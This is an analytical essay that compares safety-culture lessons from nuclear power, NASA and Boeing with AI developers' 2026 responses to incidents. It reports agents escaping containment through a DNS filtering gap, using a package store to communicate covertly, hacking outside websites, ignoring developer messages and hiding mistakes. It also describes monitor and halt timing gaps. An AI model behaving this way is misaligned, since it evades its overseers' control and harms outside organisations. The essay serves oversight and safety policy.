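US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant against INPO's standards. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but other companies' chief executives hear about poor grades, which can also raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that companies accept this scrutiny because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

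Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The number of shutdowns is a better measure than the number of inspections because each shutdown means something went wrong. But the government regulator also became stricter during those years and operators gained experience, so we cannot credit INPO with all of the improvement.

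Peer pressure seems to work best when someone else has the power to close a plant. INPO had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, even though there had been no accident.

The same regulator was less firm with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year for inspection, but the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Plant staff had seen acid deposits there for years. INPO's reviews had not prevented this, and because INPO does not publish them, outsiders could not judge whether the reviewers had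 been too lenient.

### NASA grounds the shuttle

The loss of *Columbia* had given NASA strong reason to adopt the six conditions, so its later record is a good test of them. *Discovery* made the first flight after the accident on 26 July 2005. *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again* (Harwood, 2005) reports that engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank and expected it to shed no piece of foam larger than a marshmallow. A new camera on the tank filmed a piece about a yard long breaking away. It missed the shuttle, but managers grounded the fleet the next day without setting a date for the next launch.

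NASA had kept flying after the foam strike of October 2002. This time it had stated beforehand how much foam it expected to lose, and the camera clearly showed that the tank had lost more. Managers also described the event as a narrow escape, not a success. Wayne Hale, then the deputy program manager, said it would have been "really bad" if the foam had come off earlier in the launch.

NASA had become better at stopping after a warning, but before the flight it had again treated a good record as evidence that it understood the foam. The foam came from a long ramp that engineers had considered removing. Bill Parsons, the program manager, said they had decided it was safe because it had caused "very few problems", and admitted that "we were wrong". Flight International reported that an early shuttle flight had lost foam from the same kind of ramp and that NASA thought it had solved the problem.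 In *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005), Hale says the loss was not among the top risks NASA expected.

### When safety officials vote no

NASA removed those ramps before the next flight, in 2006. Engineers still worried about smaller foam ramps over 37 metal fittings on the tank, and a new design for them had failed in wind tunnel tests. NASA formally classed the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). If "probable" means at least a 50% chance, the risk was at least 0.7% per flight, or 11% over the roughly 17 flights NASA still planned.

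No shuttle had flown with a risk in this category, which was unacceptable under NASA's rules. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, refused to endorse the launch. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the shuttle but not the crew, who could wait on the space station for rescue, and that NASA had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted this. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

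The written category helped because it prevented the people running the shuttle program from accepting the risk by themselves. The dispute therefore reached the top of the agency, whereas Thiokol's objections in 1986 had stopped well below it. But Griffin was responsible for the schedule as well as safety, and nobody outside NASA's management had to agree. The rescue plan also depended on a second shuttle with the same ramps.

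O'Connor said that people had become more comfortable with the ramps as they studied them, although "we haven't changed the design". Further study can justify that comfort, but familiarity alone can also produce it. At a later launch review, the safety and engineering chiefs again voted no because of the ramps and again did not object to flying, according to a status report on SpaceRef. If a "no" vote never stops a launch, people may start to treat it as routine.

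### Water in a helmet

On 16 July 2013, the astronaut Luca Parmitano was 44 minutes into a spacewalk outside the International Space Station when he felt water on the back of his head. It spread over his eyes, nose and ears, and he had to feel his way back to the airlock along his safety cable. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013) puts the amount at 1 to 1.5 litres, enough to suffocate him. Mission control ended the spacewalk about 23 minutes after the first mention of water.

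The same suit had leaked a week earlier. *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (Hansen, 2019) recounts that Parmitano's helmet contained almost half a litre of water after his previous spacewalk. The team assumed his drink bag had leaked, replaced it and went ahead with the next spacewalk on schedule. The real cause was a blockage in the device that separates water from the suit's air supply.

NASA's investigators, whom Chris Hansen led, identified five root causes:

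- The program's emphasis on crew time for research discouraged staff from asking for time to investigate problems.
- People believed that drink bags leaked, and nobody challenged this explanation.
- Flight controllers were reluctant to file an anomaly report because they thought it would start a long investigation.
- Nobody had worked out how water from the air supply would behave around a head in weightlessness.
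- Staff had come to see small amounts of water in the helmet as normal.

The last cause is a clear example of normalization. Staff knew that water could react with the helmet's anti-fog coating and irritate the eyes, but they had come to accept small leaks because none had caused a serious close call. When Parmitano reported water, they discussed the irritation and fogging they knew about and did not think of drowning.

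The investigators blamed no individuals and judged that the astronaut and the flight controllers had performed well given what they knew, since nobody had seen this failure before. But they concluded that a proper investigation of the first leak would probably have found the fault.

NASA then added an absorbent pad and a snorkel to the helmet and wrote procedures for responding to water. It still accepted small amounts, as long as they did not interfere with breathing or vision. In March 2022 another astronaut found water in his helmet, though less than Parmitano had. This time NASA suspended spacewalks after the smaller leak, though it took almost two months, until May. It did so partly because such events were adding up and the suits were ageing.

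### Adding up small changes

NASA's spacesuit shows how far a limit can move when people judge each extension separately. In 1982 NASA certified the suit for a single shuttle mission. According to Hansen's presentation, NASA certified it in 1995 for 25 spacewalks over 180 days, then extended the period to one year in 2000, two in 2003, three in 2007 and six in 2008. Each of these four extensions at most doubled the period, but together they multiplied it by twelve.

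Each extension may have been reasonable, and the last came with extra maintenance. The blockage came from contaminated water filters, not simply from age. But Hansen notes that contamination was much less likely in the shuttle era, when suits returned to Earth after each mission. An engineer comparing six years with three could easily miss how much the suit's use had changed from what its designers had planned for.

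Nuclear plants handle a similar problem better. Radiation gradually makes the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, so many plants put samples of the original steel inside the vessel when it starts up. Over the years, staff remove and test samples, then compare the results with tests on steel that was never in the reactor. Regulations set in advance how brittle the steel may become before the owner must show that the vessel is still safe. This works because brittleness is easy to measure and the plants kept samples of the original steel.

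### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations in which the nose was pitched steeply upward. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

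An outside regulator should be able to notice when several acceptable changes add up to a dangerous one, but the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Delegation is practical because the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best, and a regulator could not easily hire enough engineers to repeat their work. But it also makes the regulator depend on the company to tell it which changes matter. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, since that spared airlines expensive simulator training.

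Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. A safety authority can therefore be legally separate from a company and still fail to act independently.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed, according to the congressional committee that investigated. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months later.

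The MAX had no long series of visible faults that people learned to accept, so it is weaker evidence of normalization than the O-rings. It is more useful as evidence of what happens when no outsider tracks the total change to a design.

### Can organizations learn to avoid accidents?

Supporters of high-reliability theory think organizations can run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. The theory grew out of research on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had done so. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits these organizations share. They worry constantly about failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people with the most expertise make urgent decisions, whatever their rank.

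In an often-cited example, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day. The example combines protection for people who report problems with a default of halting work when they do.

Charles Perrow, who criticized Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, was more pessimistic. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. They can also encourage risk-taking. Sedlar and colleagues found several papers suggesting that people take more shortcuts after a new protective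 measure makes them feel safe.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the archives, including false warnings of attack during the Cuban missile crisis, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation had suggested high reliability. Military organizations often failed to learn from these close calls because admitting a problem could damage careers and reputations. On this view, some of the organizations that high-reliability researchers admired may only have been lucky.

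The sociologist Barry Turner and the psychologist James Reason took a middle position. As Sedlar and colleagues summarize their views, both held that accidents usually have warning signs that people can find and deal with, although Reason agreed with Perrow that complex systems contain more hidden faults.

The theories conflict less than they seem to, because better habits can make accidents rarer even if nothing can rule them out. Suppose an organization halves its yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 39% to 22%. That would be a great success for an airline, but 22% is still far too high for a technology where a single accident would be intolerable. In that case, Perrow's conclusion that people should abandon or redesign some systems becomes more persuasive.

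NASA's record partly supports both sides. The agency became quicker to halt operations, but hazards it thought it understood kept surprising it. It also adopted the language of high reliability. Hansen's 2019 presentation recommends "a preoccupation with failure", though recommending this is much easier than persuading a busy flight controller to file a report.

Fewer minor incidents may not mean a lower risk of disaster. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) observes that many industries stop making progress on minor incidents and injuries and are still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. A company should therefore sort its near misses by how bad they could have been, because even many reports of minor injuries, such as twisted ankles, are little help in estimating the chance of an explosion.

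### What the research supports

Barkett and colleagues cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues as evidence that normalization occurs in many industries. The reviewers searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers. Of these, 33 met their criteria, including 14 about healthcare. They sorted the papers' claims into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences, and combined the themes into a model of how normalization develops.

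The evidence behind the model is thin. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on existing accident reports, and only one person coded them. The reviewers describe their model as untested and say they cannot recommend specific interventions. They searched for papers that used terms such as "normalization of deviance", so it is no surprise that they found it in every industry. A fair test would need to include organizations that tolerated deviations for years without an accident, and others that corrected them.

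Robin Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission and found that the number declined before both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters. They thought staff had probably stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them. A decline can also mean that engineers have fixed the problems, so an organization needs to record why each kind of report stopped.

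### The cost of false alarms

Halting for every anomaly would not necessarily make an organization safer. Sedlar and colleagues cite research on train drivers who pass warning signals so often, on some journeys constantly, that they learn to discount them. In medicine and firefighting, stopping can itself kill someone.

Too much caution can also lead to later carelessness. The political scientist Larry Heimann, whose work the review discusses, describes a cycle in which an organization starts with strict rules and has few accidents. Its managers then notice how much the rules cost and start removing those that seem unnecessary, until a major failure occurs. If this is right, each unnecessary halt does lasting damage by giving managers an argument for relaxing the rules.

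Alarms are easy to dismiss partly because emergencies are rare, which means that even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose a plant has one real emergency in every 10,000 shifts. Its alarm always detects the emergency, but also goes off by mistake in 1% of other shifts. Over 10,000 shifts, staff will hear about 100 false alarms and one real one, so someone who ignores every alarm will be right about 99% of them.

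It can still make sense to stop each time. If a halt causes a loss of *C* and a missed emergency causes a loss of *L*, halting is better on average when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds *C*/*L*. Here that probability is about 1%, so halting is worthwhile if the loss from a missed emergency would be more than about 100 times the loss from a halt. Ending a spacewalk early loses some hours of work, while continuing one too long may kill someone. The answer could be different for a nuisance alarm about a minor leak in a factory.

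A quick second check makes the choice easier. If it rules out 95 of the 100 false alarms and never dismisses a real one, staff have only six alarms that need a full response, one of them real. ASRS analysts do something like this when they screen thousands of reports a month and send out only a few alerts. The check has to be good, because a careless one would only help staff dismiss warnings faster.

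Flight controllers in July 2013 thought they had to choose between a long investigation and none. A quick check, such as testing the drink bag for leaks before the next spacewalk, could have shown them that their explanation was wrong.

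## How AI developers and governments respond to anomalies

In the months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted several practices similar to those in aviation and nuclear power. It halted training twice, wrote a rule for when staff must stop a suspicious run, built a central halt system, and set itself deadlines for publicly disclosing incidents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted some of these practices. Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly for events that have already caused serious harm.

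Measured against the six conditions that seem to help other hazardous industries correct small anomalies, AI practice in December 2026 is patchy:

| Condition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits written down before operation | Partly met | OpenAI has rules for internet access and serious alerts, but its standard for safety cases is unfinished |
| Crossing a limit halts operation by default | Partly met | OpenAI has an automatic shutdown, but it failed in September |
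| Someone outside the production chain can halt operation | Partly met | A board committee can block OpenAI's releases, but executives make most decisions |
| People can report problems without punishment | Partly met | The law protects some disclosures, but OpenAI's dismissals have made staff wary |
| Independent investigators publish what they find | Partly met | Outsiders publish, on terms they agree with the company |
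| Someone tracks total change from a fixed baseline | Absent | Companies publish single incidents and comparisons with the last model |

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had the worst known incident and has published a lot about its response. Its rules are only a few months old, so there is little record of how staff apply them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped all research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, and staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, staff tightened security in the research environment,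 tried to break into it, and extended their monitoring.

Outsiders can't easily tell what ended that pause, because OpenAI listed the work it had done but no test that the new safeguards had to pass. It was stricter about its largest planned training run. There it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, keeping the run on hold until smaller runs had given more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended.

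Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

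OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it investigated the cause and blocked the route at two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This time OpenAI had said in advance that the pause would end only once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one.

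In June, OpenAI's staff found agents moving through the research network and let the run continue. In September, the company gave up 11 days of work on its best models over a lesser escape, in which an agent asked a chatbot for help and did no known harm. This is strong evidence against growing tolerance at OpenAI. But the US Senate was already investigating the company, and the press was reporting new incidents almost daily, so OpenAI could hardly have ignored another escape. Its response to a similar escape when it was under less scrutiny would be better evidence of its habits.

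Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made such pauses unnecessary, Axios reported, but the company later delayed its next model anyway. Its safeguards have had gaps. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, according to TechSpot.

### Thirty minutes to rule out an alert

In its August announcement, OpenAI also set a rule for serious alerts. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

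Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to stop the run. They knew the alert was genuine because they had traced it and seen agents using the package store to communicate. Paging three teams at once also reduces structural secrecy, because security engineers and alignment researchers now get the same alert.

If OpenAI classed the September escape as a serious alert, it broke its own time limit a month after publishing it. The run continued five times as long as the rule allows. The failure was mostly technical if the responders thought the automatic shutdown had worked. It would be more worrying if they knew the run was continuing, because they would have disregarded a new safety rule the first time it is known to have mattered.

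In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. 日本時事新聞 reports that it stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output, whereas a fault in the shutdown system in September let the run continue.

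The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to decide. Agents could therefore keep working for an hour without anyone breaking the rules. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, and a group that size would do 10,000 agent-hours of work in that time.

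OpenAI no longer waits for people to decide what to do about the most obvious violation, a model in training reaching the internet. If its monitors detect this, the system automatically halts the job and pages the security team. The *Columbia* managers lacked a default like this. However, false alarms will waste training time, and staff may come to resent them. If OpenAI recorded how often people override or switch off the automatic halt, it could see early whether staff were getting used to the alerts.

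That tripwire disappears when OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work, because the model may then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November document behind the Japanese report, describes alignment tests before a model leaves the sandbox and closer monitoring once staff are using it, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. Such attempts are harder to detect than a forbidden connection, since an e-mail with an attachment could be a leak or ordinary work.

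### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while its best models were still on hold, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It has published initial guidelines and is working on a framework to turn them into rules.

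*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Making such a case for training is harder because the model changes while people are relying on the argument. A case that staff write on the first day of training may describe a much weaker model than the one they have a month later.

One solution is to state what would invalidate the argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, requires staff to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If the conditions are specific, they can serve as tripwires. For example, a justification that depended on agents being unable to reach the internet would have lapsed on 20 September. But the framework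 applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

The new guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If staff had to revise a safety case after every anomaly, it would avoid a weakness of NASA's hazard analysis, which staff updated only after design changes.

A safety case can also be a product of normalization. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. In an official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as documenting what they already believed. An AI developer could make the same mistake if the staff writing the safety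 case knew the training run would go ahead whatever they found.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents, but different events trigger them. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires regular risk reports. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

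OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier in a model's life than either of these. This is an advantage because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests. But much of the proposal is still a plan, while Anthropic has published reports that outsiders can criticize.

### Who can order a halt

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leaders decide whether to accept a serious risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the leaders can approve or reject its advice. This resembles NASA in 2006, when the administrator who overruled the safety chief was also responsible for the launch schedule.

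A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions and can block the release of a model it considers unsafe. Because it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, the committee is further from production pressure than the executives are. But it can act only on what it knows about, and in early July even the leaders responsible for OpenAI's response did not know that agents had built a message board.

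Governments have more power over products than over training. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. Such an order would come too late for a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. In the United States, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the September delay with a push by lawmakers to require kill switches. OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown at the time, so a law would do more good if it also required companies to test their switches regularly.

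### Deadlines for telling the public

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment staff then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, take longer. Staff who disagree with a decision to withhold an incident can raise it with senior leaders.

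OpenAI says it favours publication even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. This is the right approach to near misses. Some of the first six cases were small. In one, a model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 summaries of this kind. In others, models uploaded data to public websites without asking the user, or tried to hide mistakes. In another, agents used OpenAI's package store as a message board, the behaviour that staff had seen in May.

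The deadlines are weakest where outsiders have the most at stake, because a case that involves another organization will usually go on the slow track. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A short deadline for privately warning victims would solve most of this problem. There can be good reasons to delay publication, for instance if the victim still has to repair a flaw, but they do not justify a delay in telling the victim.

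A deadline also doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. If both are right, that case went unnoticed for more than four months.

The system is voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both disclosed problems with their models, but neither appears to have published deadlines like OpenAI's.

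### Outside investigators

METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack under an agreement that excluded the earlier warnings and OpenAI's own decisions. One could object that an inquiry is not independent if its subject chooses what it may examine. Even if the investigators were honest about everything they saw, their report could still mislead readers, because the agents' behaviour would get far more attention than the company's.

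The limited access was still worth having, because METR had no legal power to demand records and would have learned much less without accepting OpenAI's terms. METR published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI and stated the limits of its work, so readers can see which questions remain open. The main one is why staff let the June run continue, and answering it would take interviews and internal messages. NASA's investigators had both when they investigated the water in Luca Parmitano's helmet, and most of the root causes they found were about how people worked.

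In November OpenAI began a more lasting arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols include secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish their own conclusions, but they work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

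In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The comparison overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank examiner works for the regulator and a bank cannot end the examinations. Assessors at an AI company know that it could decline to renew the agreement if it disliked their reports.

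Continuous access makes normalization easier to detect. An investigator who arrives after a disaster must reconstruct what people used to consider normal, often from incomplete records. An assessor who had been at OpenAI from May to July could have watched staff respond to each warning and asked why the second one caused so little alarm. METR can also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, although its assessors may eventually come to see both companies' habits as normal.

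Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without a company's permission. In September Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. The department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems, and OpenAI had not confirmed the incident when TechSpot covered it. Transluce could see the agents' traces on the internet, but only OpenAI's records could show whose agents they were. A Senate committee can demand such records, so the Senate's investigation of OpenAI may answer questions that METR could not.

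### The dismissal of three researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October and reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

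In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). They also accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They warned in the letter that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had previously been integral to the job.

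OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called their conduct a significant breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reason to control its secrets, and even aviation's confidential reporting system gives no immunity for deliberate violations. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. An engineer who is unsure which conversations are allowed may decide not to mention a strange result to anyone outside the team, and the company would not know that the result had gone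 unreported.

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, protects some AI workers who report dangers. Employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, a general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

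None of this clearly covers a conversation with an independent safety group, which OpenAI reportedly accused the three of having, or a worry about a small anomaly that the employee cannot yet connect to a catastrophe. Pilots, by contrast, can report even minor mistakes to NASA in confidence. OpenAI now lets its embedded assessors talk with employees, and these discussions could serve a similar purpose if managers do not learn who said what.

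### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 has required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so neither requires reports on smaller models. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

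| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Death and other serious harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
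| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned behaviour, even if its importance is uncertain | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few anomalies come close to that threshold. The law's clause on deception is the most relevant to early warnings. It requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to produce it.

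### Whether OpenAI would have had to report its early warnings

OpenAI's staff probably had no legal duty to report any of the three warnings they noticed before the attack. The agents they saw in May had got past limits on communication and internet access, but nobody was hurt, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that staff saw the agents deceive anyone. The same was true of the agents behind the June alert. They were also taking part in a hacking test, so a company lawyer could argue that the test was meant to produce such behaviour, though this argument is weak because the test did not ask them to hack OpenAI itself.

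The discovery on 5 July that agents controlled the package store is the most plausible candidate for a reportable incident. In Europe it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. However, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the later attack, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In California, the discovery would have been reportable only if OpenAI had concluded that the agents had deceived it and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

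Even if all these rules had applied, some of the deadlines would have been too long. Counting from 5 July, a report would have been due in New York by 8 July and in Europe by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. In California it would have been due by 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

A timely report would have helped only if the recipient had acted on it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but has no power to stop a training run. It will publish anonymized summaries once a year, which may help researchers but will not warn the next victim.

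There is a reasonable case for high thresholds, because AI companies run so many tests that an agency receiving a report on every odd result could easily overlook the important ones. Aviation deals with this by requiring airlines to notify the government promptly of accidents and serious incidents, while reports of minor hazards go to NASA. AI has the beginnings of a system for reporting serious incidents, but nothing like the one for minor hazards. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers small anomalies, but OpenAI decides which to publish.

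### Counting from a fixed starting point

Neither the new laws nor OpenAI's disclosures would show a slow change in how often agents cross their limits. Each report describes one incident, and readers can't tell whether 27 summaries with instructions to ignore the developer are many or few without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked. A useful series would give how many times per million runs agents tried to cross a stated limit, using the same limit each year.

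OpenAI now has most of the data for this, because it monitors all use of its most advanced models in research. But a better monitor catches more attempts, so the number caught could rise even as the models improve. The company could correct for this by running its latest monitor on stored records from earlier models. It did something similar when it checked whether its August monitor would have caught the agents in July.

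OpenAI also replays past sessions of Codex, its coding agent, to see how a new model would behave before staff start using it. If it kept one set of sessions unchanged and published every model's results, readers could compare a model from 2028 directly with models from 2026. The set would gradually become less useful, since people will give agents harder tasks and models may learn to recognize the old ones. OpenAI could add new sessions each year and keep reporting results for the original set separately.
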